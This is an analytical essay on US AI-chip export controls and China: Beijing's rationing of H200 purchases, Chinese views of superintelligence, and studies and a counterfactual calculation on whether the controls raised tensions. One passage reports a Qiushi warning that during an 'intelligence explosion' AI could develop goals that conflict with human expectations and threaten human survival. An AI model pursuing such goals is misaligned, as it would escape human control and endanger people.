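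A better explanation, judging by the conditions Beijing set, is that it wanted to create customers for Chinese chips. Bresnick reports that it told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. Officials reportedly also told AI companies to use Chinese chips for inference (running a finished model), while they considered allowing the H200 for advanced research. In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that companies had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs, and that analysts saw the policy as a way to "temporarily ease" a training bottleneck while Chinese chipmakers improved.

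The distinction between training and inference makes technical sense. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute explained in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) that Chinese processors can already do much of the work of running models. Training the next generation is harder because thousands of chips must work together reliably for months. Officials who reserve scarce Nvidia chips for training therefore seem to understand where the chips are most useful.

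Fear of hidden access probably played some part. Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20, and The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) lists cybersecurity among the government's concerns a year later. But it was probably not the main worry, because Beijing later approved the H200 for some of the country's most important AI companies. It also let them use Nvidia chips abroad, where China has less control over who can access the data.

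Distrust of American supply is a stronger reason. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a commerce ministry research institute, told Global Times that Washington eases export controls "for a while, then revokes the licenses". On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related products to China. Chen estimated that Chinese companies could keep their current operations going for six to twelve months with the H20s and H200s already in the country. A company that had built everything around Nvidia's chips would now be in more trouble than one that had spent the year adapting its software to Huawei's.

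Beijing's restrictions on H200 purchases suggest that Chinese leaders did not expect the next two years of AI training to settle the rivalry with the United States. If they had, they should have bought every H200 on offer and worried about Huawei's sales later, but they approved purchases slowly. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

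Two facts weaken this argument: imports grew after August, and Chinese companies could also use chips abroad. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of H200s and similar products to China in the quarter that ended in October, or roughly 40,000 to 96,000 chips at Allen's price of $25,000 to $60,000 for a leading AI chip. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 H200s, more than the 75,000 in other reports, and that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Beijing could therefore reserve much of the home market for Chinese chipmakers without denying its AI companies computing power. The American data-centre rule of November 2026 makes that compromise much harder to maintain.

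### Could computing power decide the rivalry?

China's leaders now treat computing power as a national priority. Their five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and devotes a chapter to computing power, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026). Their most prominent goal is to spread AI through 90 percent of the economy by 2030. A country could reach that goal with many good chips, without building the world's most powerful model.

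Yang Jianlei defends a similar approach in a June 2026 essay in Red Flag Manuscripts, a Communist Party journal. Yang admits that China has not fundamentally escaped foreign control of high-end training chips, but hopes that foreign restrictions will push China to give up the Western "brute-force" habit of piling up computing power and electricity, and to find a method better suited to its strengths. Yang lists these as a plentiful and stable electricity supply, a complete range of industries, factories where things can be tried out, large amounts of data, and a state that can coordinate the effort.

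This could be a sincere judgement or a way to make the best of a shortage, and the essay alone does not show which. The results give the judgement some support. Most of the experts VandeHei consulted in September 2026 thought Chinese models were about half a year behind the best American ones, despite much lower investment. But those models do not prove that China can do without American chips, because ByteDance and Alibaba train theirs partly on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres.

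China's armed forces also seem to see AI as a set of useful tools rather than a single decisive weapon. Bresnick describes a study of thousands of their procurement documents by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The military sought drone swarms, software to identify targets, systems to help commanders decide and algorithms for targeting satellites. Many of the contracts were small and short, which suggests that the military was testing what worked. Some of these uses need advanced chips, and the military has tried to get American ones, but image recognition and several other uses don't need them.

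People who believe computing power could be decisive usually predict superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in almost every field. If AI becomes able to improve itself (recursive self-improvement), the country with the most chips might pull ahead so quickly that nobody could catch up. Specialists disagree about whether anyone important in China believes this.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that China's political leaders share the American view of advanced AI. In interviews published in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), he said that they cared about AI far more than any other technology, but that Xi saw it mainly as a way to improve many other industries. American AI researchers have long expected human-level AI and interpret each new result accordingly, while Sheehan thinks Chinese leaders look at the same results without assuming where they lead. He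 also questions the American theory that superintelligence would let one country disarm another, which he says nuclear specialists find hard to believe. If they are right, Chinese leaders haven't underestimated computing power, and some American officials have overestimated it.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese companies take the prospect more seriously than most people think, though he called this an outlier's view. DeepSeek and Moonshot both say their goal is artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human experts in most fields, and other companies have discussed self-improvement on calls with investors. A leaked transcript of a private meeting in May 2026 showed that Liang was committed to the same goal. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) adds that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to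 train itself entirely, but suspects that Chinese companies expect human-level AI and nothing far beyond it yet.

Sheehan was describing politicians and Chorzempa companies, so their views conflict less than they seem to. Even Chinese scientists who expect human-level AI may not put computing power first, according to the researcher Zilan Qian, because many of them expect such AI to emerge gradually through robots that learn from the physical world, more than through a sudden burst of self-improving software. Qian suggests that each country imagines a future that suits what it already has, which is factories for China and chips for the United States. A long shortage of chips might therefore lead Chinese researchers to value them less.

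Official statements about the dangers of superintelligence have become more striking. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication, but jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion and not a change of policy. Earlier that month Fan Yaolin, a researcher at an industry ministry centre, argued in Guangming Daily that people should want general AI only if they can monitor and restrain it.

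Other officials are more worried about what people will do with AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that foreigners could use it for "cognitive warfare" and threaten the country's political system. In *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke contrasts this worry with Silicon Valley's fear that AI itself will destroy humanity.

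Xi's own position lies somewhere in between. *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that he asked in a July 2026 speech in Shanghai how people could get along with "thinking machines". *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he wanted AI to remain under human control and opposed "overstretching" national security in AI, the same complaint that Chinese ministries make about chip controls. *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era* (Ma, 2026) interprets his presence at the conference as a sign that Beijing now sees AI as a pillar of its geopolitical strategy.

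None of these statements shows that Chinese leaders see superintelligence as a prize that the country with the most chips will win. A person can fear a technology without expecting it to decide a contest between states, and Qiushi used its warning to argue for international cooperation. Leaders who did see it that way might not say so publicly, since they became secretive about chips after 2015. Their behaviour is better evidence. Their rationing of the H200 suggests that by the summer of 2026 they either doubted that computing power would be decisive or thought they had several years to catch up.

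Official opinion in China can change a great deal. The China analyst Kyle Chan argues in *How China became climate-pilled* (2026) that policymakers reached a turning point on climate change in the late 2000s and now sincerely believe in the danger. Chan thinks they will take AI safety seriously once they see it as a problem for China itself and not as a foreign demand. They could change their minds about computing power in the same way, perhaps after an American company announced a self-improving model. Beijing would then find the chip controls it has put up with since 2022 far more threatening, even if Washington had not changed them.

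## Would the controls and the rivalry have come anyway?

Blaming the chip controls for tension assumes that relations would have been better without them. Three claims challenge that assumption:

- Washington would have imposed similar controls whoever argued for them.
- China would have tried to replace American chips regardless.
- The two countries would have fallen out anyway over Taiwan, tariffs and military competition.

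These are separate claims. If Washington was bound to impose controls, a particular adviser or senator made little difference, but the controls may still have done a lot of damage. If China had already chosen self-reliance, later controls did not cause that choice, though they may have caused retaliation. If relations were already getting worse for other reasons, the controls could still have sped up the decline.

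### Would Washington have acted whoever was in charge?

American controls on technology for China are older than the dispute over AI. In 2007, under President George W. Bush, BIS began requiring licences for some civilian goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they would serve China's military. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, according to *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). After public comments, BIS dropped 18 of them, considering how useful each was to the military, how much of it American companies exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. The rule arose from worry about China's armed forces, but objections to the draft helped decide which products it covered.

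The first Trump administration went much further. Besides acting against ZTE and Huawei, it put the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List in October 2018, days before prosecutors charged the company with stealing Micron's technology. It listed SMIC in 2020, and from 2019 it worked with the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) counts no more than 25 Chinese additions to the Entity List in any year before 2018 and an average of 140 a year since, including 204 in 2020, under Trump, and 308 in 2024, under Biden.

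Particular people may have mattered more to the reasoning behind the 2022 rule. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) traces the chokepoint idea to articles that Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan, then researchers at Georgetown University, published in 2020. A national commission on AI took up the idea the following year. But the Trump administration was already using a chokepoint when it approached the Dutch in 2019, so Washington would probably have restricted chipmaking equipment without those articles. It is less clear that Washington would have banned exports of the best AI chips to a whole country, or done so before ChatGPT appeared. After ChatGPT, many more people would have thought of the case for controlling those chips.

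Chip export controls now have support from both parties in Congress. In March 2026 a House committee voted 42–0 for a bill to make companies track where advanced chips end up, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the MATCH Act, which aims to stop allies from selling chipmaking equipment to Chinese factories and would apply American controls to the allies' companies if their governments did not act. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H200, for at least 18 months. By 9 December the House had included all three measures in its final version of the annual defence bill, and The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass them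 within days.

The scandal over Jensen Huang affected when Congress acted more than what it wanted, so the timing was partly a matter of chance. Lawmakers had been working on the bills for months, but anger at Huang pushed them forward. Nvidia had rehired him after his resignation in November, and he had just testified about whether he knowingly helped chips reach China. IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) had reported in November that senior members of both parties were citing the allegations against him as a reason for tighter controls.

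Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China is the best counterexample to the claim that Washington was bound to act. The president had become keener on selling chips to China even though Congress had not. The White House had also backed Nvidia's successful lobbying to remove the Gain AI Act from the 2025 defence bill. Charles Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused Trump of being the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". The White House replied that its controls were the most rigorous in modern history.

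In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), who wants stricter controls, gave the Senate banking committee other examples of loosening, including that additions to the Entity List in 2026 were heading for their lowest number in a decade. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a president relaxing controls while Congress tried to tighten them, which left allies unsure which policy to plan for.

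A president can therefore hold back a popular control, but perhaps not for long. The Gain AI Act failed in 2025, and a similar measure was close to passing a year later. The Biden administration restricted remote access to chips in January 2025 and the Trump administration dropped the restriction, but BIS issued a new one 22 months later. According to Feith, the Trump administration also seems to have accidentally left Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries free to buy Blackwell chips when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. BIS told exporters a year later that such sales needed a licence.

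The Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing scheme has not returned, and the Trump administration shelved the Affiliates Rule after China retaliated. Some control on AI chips was very likely under any president after 2022, but its timing, its breadth and Washington's willingness to trade it away depended on who held office.

### Did China make its decision in 2018?

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS study of China's chip strategy, argues that the ZTE ban of April 2018 was the decisive moment for China, and that the United States therefore lost little by imposing the October 2022 rule. Cutting off a customer encourages it to find other suppliers, as Europe did when Russia used gas exports against it, so holding back from a cutoff makes sense only while it keeps the customer dependent.

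In Allen's account, holding back no longer achieved this after the ZTE ban. By the time Biden took office, Chinese leaders were convinced they could never trust the United States on chips and were trying to replace American technology as fast as possible. American firms would eventually lose their Chinese customers whether or not Washington imposed further controls. Allen concludes that Washington therefore had little to gain from reassuring China and needed to make sure China's self-reliance policy failed.

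Chinese speeches, chip policy and stockpiling after 2018 support Allen's account of what the Chinese government wanted. But an American export control, the ZTE ban, changed Beijing's mind. If Allen is right, the 2022 rule may not be to blame, but the ZTE ban looks more harmful, so the argument cannot show that American controls as a whole made little difference.

Allen's argument also does not show that the 2022 rule caused little extra hostility. China could have planned to stop buying American chips and still become more hostile when the US restricted them. It retaliated in 2023 and 2024, years after it had supposedly given up on American chips.

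It also applies more to the Chinese government than to Chinese companies. The Stimson Center notes that Chinese strategy papers were already discussing dependence on foreign chips in 2009, but that years of state funding produced unimpressive results and a good deal of corruption. Chinese technology firms wanted to compete abroad, and foreign chips were better and cheaper. American controls removed that choice, and a partner at a Chinese investment fund called the controls "great news". On this account, they brought customers to the chip industry Beijing had been funding. The Stimson Center adds that lifting the controls now would not stop China's effort, so even if the controls did speed it up, Washington cannot undo that by repealing them.

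Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric cars and drones, although the United States never imposed comparable controls on them. These cases show that Beijing does not need an American ban to pursue an industry, but they don't show how quickly Chinese phone makers would have switched to Chinese chips without one. Macchiavelli, in *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, wrote that there was little or no evidence on whether controls make China decouple faster. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS, who took the other side in that exchange, answered that China's drive predated the controls and that the question is whether it would have advanced faster without them.

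### What controls did to Chinese companies

Several economists have tried to measure the extra effect with a method called difference-in-differences. They compare how firms changed after an export control with how similar, unaffected firms changed over the same period. Anything that influenced both groups equally, as a national campaign for self-reliance might, cancels out. The method can mislead if the campaign favoured the firms that Washington restricted.

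Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only products in the 18 categories that BIS dropped in 2007. The first group's imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent, and its imports of them from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. These firms raised their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Among the Chinese companies that supplied them with restricted products, patent applications related to those products rose by 361 percent.

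These large effects came more than a decade before the ZTE ban, which suggests that a control can push companies towards self-reliance even when the government is not treating it as an emergency. But BIS had kept the products with the clearest military uses, and Beijing may have been encouraging research on those anyway.

Studies disagree about how being placed on the Entity List affects Chinese firms' innovation. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, matched listed Chinese firms with unlisted ones that had similar patent records. Listing reduced a firm's patents by 9.9 percent, or by 14 percent after adjusting for citations. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Anwar, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Export controls and innovation performance*, also matched firms, but found that listing stimulated innovation.

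Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that listing raised the share of resources that Chinese firms put into research by 16.58 percent the following year, but had little or even a negative effect on what the research produced. Firms that lose their American partners may have to spend more on research and still get less from it. The study also finds that government subsidies account for some of the extra spending. If so, Beijing was still increasing its support in response to particular American actions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was already doing everything it could.

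The evidence is more consistent about suppliers. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, used records of which companies sell to which and found that after Washington restricted a Chinese firm, the firm lost American suppliers but found new Chinese ones, so its total number of suppliers hardly changed. Cao and colleagues likewise found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply technology to the restricted industries.

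American suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared these customers would pass goods on to listed firms. A control can therefore separate the two economies more than its text requires. Together, the 156 American suppliers in the study lost about $130 billion in stock market value.

The listed firms had as many suppliers as before but did not recover. Albertson and colleagues compared 149 of them with similar unlisted firms between 2012 and 2024, and found that listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent, but had no significant effect on solvency. Most of the firms survived, with a grievance and a reason to lobby Beijing for support. The study covers only a small part of the more than 1,200 Chinese organisations on the list, because most do not publish enough financial data.

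Controls may also have changed how Chinese companies develop AI. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often programmers copied open AI projects to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among Chinese developers and 0.012 among American ones. China was promoting open software before the chip controls, and Chinese AI was growing quickly for other reasons, so the paper treats this as an association, not proof of cause.

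None of these studies isolates the effect of the October 2022 rule on Chinese research, which is what Allen's argument is about. Together, though, they make it unlikely that companies were already moving as fast as the government wanted. China would have sought self-reliance without the later controls, but there would probably have been fewer willing buyers for Chinese chips.

### Would relations have soured over something else?

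Disputes over Taiwan and tariffs led to several of the worst moments of the past decade, including the cancelled military talks of August 2022 and the rare earth restrictions of April 2025, both of which could have happened without chip controls.

The rivalry also explains many of the controls. Albertson and colleagues observe that Washington adds many Chinese firms to the Entity List when relations are already strained. In 2020, for example, BIS listed companies that had helped China build military outposts in the South China Sea.

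Albertson and colleagues describe the Entity List as a way to put pressure on China where broad sanctions might cause too strong a reaction. If Washington would otherwise have imposed wider sanctions, listing those few construction firms may have left relations better than they would have been.

But the controls can add to the risk created by other causes of hostility, and they may add more when relations are already bad. China responded far more forcefully to the Affiliates Rule than to the broader rule of October 2022. The Affiliates Rule came during a tariff dispute, when China also had better ways to retaliate. A government that is already angry may retaliate over a technical change it would otherwise have tolerated.

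### Counting only the added effect

A calculation with invented numbers shows how to combine these claims. Suppose that Taiwan, tariffs and everything else create a 20 percent chance each year that China will impose a serious countermeasure, such as a ban on mineral exports, and that a new chip control raises this to 50 percent. Suppose also that if Washington does not impose the control now, there is an 80 percent chance it will impose the same one a year later.

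In the first year, the choice is between having the control and not having it, so acting now adds the full 30 points. From the second year on, the control would probably exist either way. The expected risk if Washington had waited is

(0.8 × 50) + (0.2 × 20) = 44 percent.

Acting early therefore adds only 50 − 44 = 6 points in each later year.

Over five years, the additions come to 30 + (4 × 6) = 54 points, or about half an extra year with a serious countermeasure. Attributing the full 30-point rise to the decision every year would give 150 points, nearly three times as many. The total depends heavily on the assumptions. It would be 102 points if the chance of a later control were only 40 percent, and 78 if the control were 80 percent likely but took two years to come.

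Based on the recent record, a delay of one or two years and a high chance of eventual adoption seem reasonable assumptions for a restriction with wide support in Congress. An 80 percent chance is probably too high for something like the Affiliates Rule, which Washington gave up under pressure from China, so a person who advocated that rule would bear more of the blame for what followed.

### What the calculation leaves out

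The calculation assumes that the later control would be the same as the earlier one. But the October 2022 rule covered all of China, and a different administration could have chosen a much narrower one. If BIS would otherwise have restricted chips only for military buyers, and that would have raised the yearly risk to 35 percent instead of 50, the expected risk after waiting is (0.8 × 35) + (0.2 × 20) = 32 percent. Acting early then adds 18 percentage points to the yearly risk instead of 6.

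A later control could also provoke more anger, because by then Chinese companies would rely on the chips. Suppose it would raise the risk to 60 percent. The expected risk after waiting would then be (0.8 × 60) + (0.2 × 20) = 52 percent, 2 points higher than if Washington had acted at once. The early control would still raise the risk in its first year, but would slightly reduce it afterwards. A later control could instead provoke less anger, since China might care less about losing American chips once it can make good ones itself.

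Allied support also complicates the comparison. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) uses monthly trade data for 32 kinds of product to study four rounds of American controls between 2020 and 2023. American chip exports to China fell by 21 percent, but other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by an average of 66.2 percent, or about $11.45 billion a year. European equipment exports rose most, by 139 percent. Some of this equipment was probably for factories China had already planned, but the increase is also consistent with Chinese companies buying machines before American allies could restrict them.

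A control that Washington imposes alone may harm China less than one it imposes later with the Netherlands and Japan, and give it less reason to retaliate. But an early American rule may persuade the allies to join. If the Dutch and Japanese governments would not have imposed their 2023 restrictions without an American example, the October 2022 rule also brought about those restrictions, and treating it as one control arriving a year early underestimates its effect.

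The 80 percent figure can also change in response to the first decision. China's retaliation might lead Congress to demand further controls, and might also persuade a president to suspend existing ones. Both happened after September 2025. The Trump administration suspended the Affiliates Rule, and lawmakers continued to push stricter bills. An early control can set off events that a later one would not have, which a single percentage can't capture.

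### Does "someone else would do it" excuse anything?

People can use this reasoning to excuse almost any act. An arms dealer who sells rifles to a warlord can say that another dealer would have made the sale. If every dealer says this, then by this reasoning none of them made a difference, even though the warlord has the rifles only because dealers sell them.

The calculation estimates how much difference one decision made. This does not settle who deserves blame, because several people can share responsibility for an outcome that none of them could have prevented alone. For example, an official who drafts a control knowing that a colleague would otherwise have drafted it changes little, but still chooses to take part.

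It also matters who is deciding. An adviser, a senator or a research institute can reasonably point out that others wanted the same control, but the US government as a whole cannot, because nobody else can impose American export controls. If it excuses a rule today by saying it would have adopted it next year, it is citing its own future choice. The relevant alternative for the government is to have no such control in either year, so the added risk in the example is 30 points every year.

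The excuse that someone else would have acted anyway is sometimes true. An American equipment maker that wants to keep selling to China can say that a European rival will otherwise get the order, and the figures from Bonnet and colleagues suggest that this often happens. In other cases the excuse is a self-serving guess. Anyone who relies on it should be able to name who else would have acted and roughly when, and should expect the answer to be less certain than the 80 percent figure implies.

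The discount must also apply to the benefits. If the same control would probably have arrived a year later, its advocates can take credit for only about a year of slower Chinese AI development, plus a small share of what follows. They cannot claim the whole security gain while dismissing the retaliation as something that would have happened anyway. The same standard applies to Beijing's defenders when they say the United States left China no choice but to restrict rare earths, since China had spent years preparing the means to do so.
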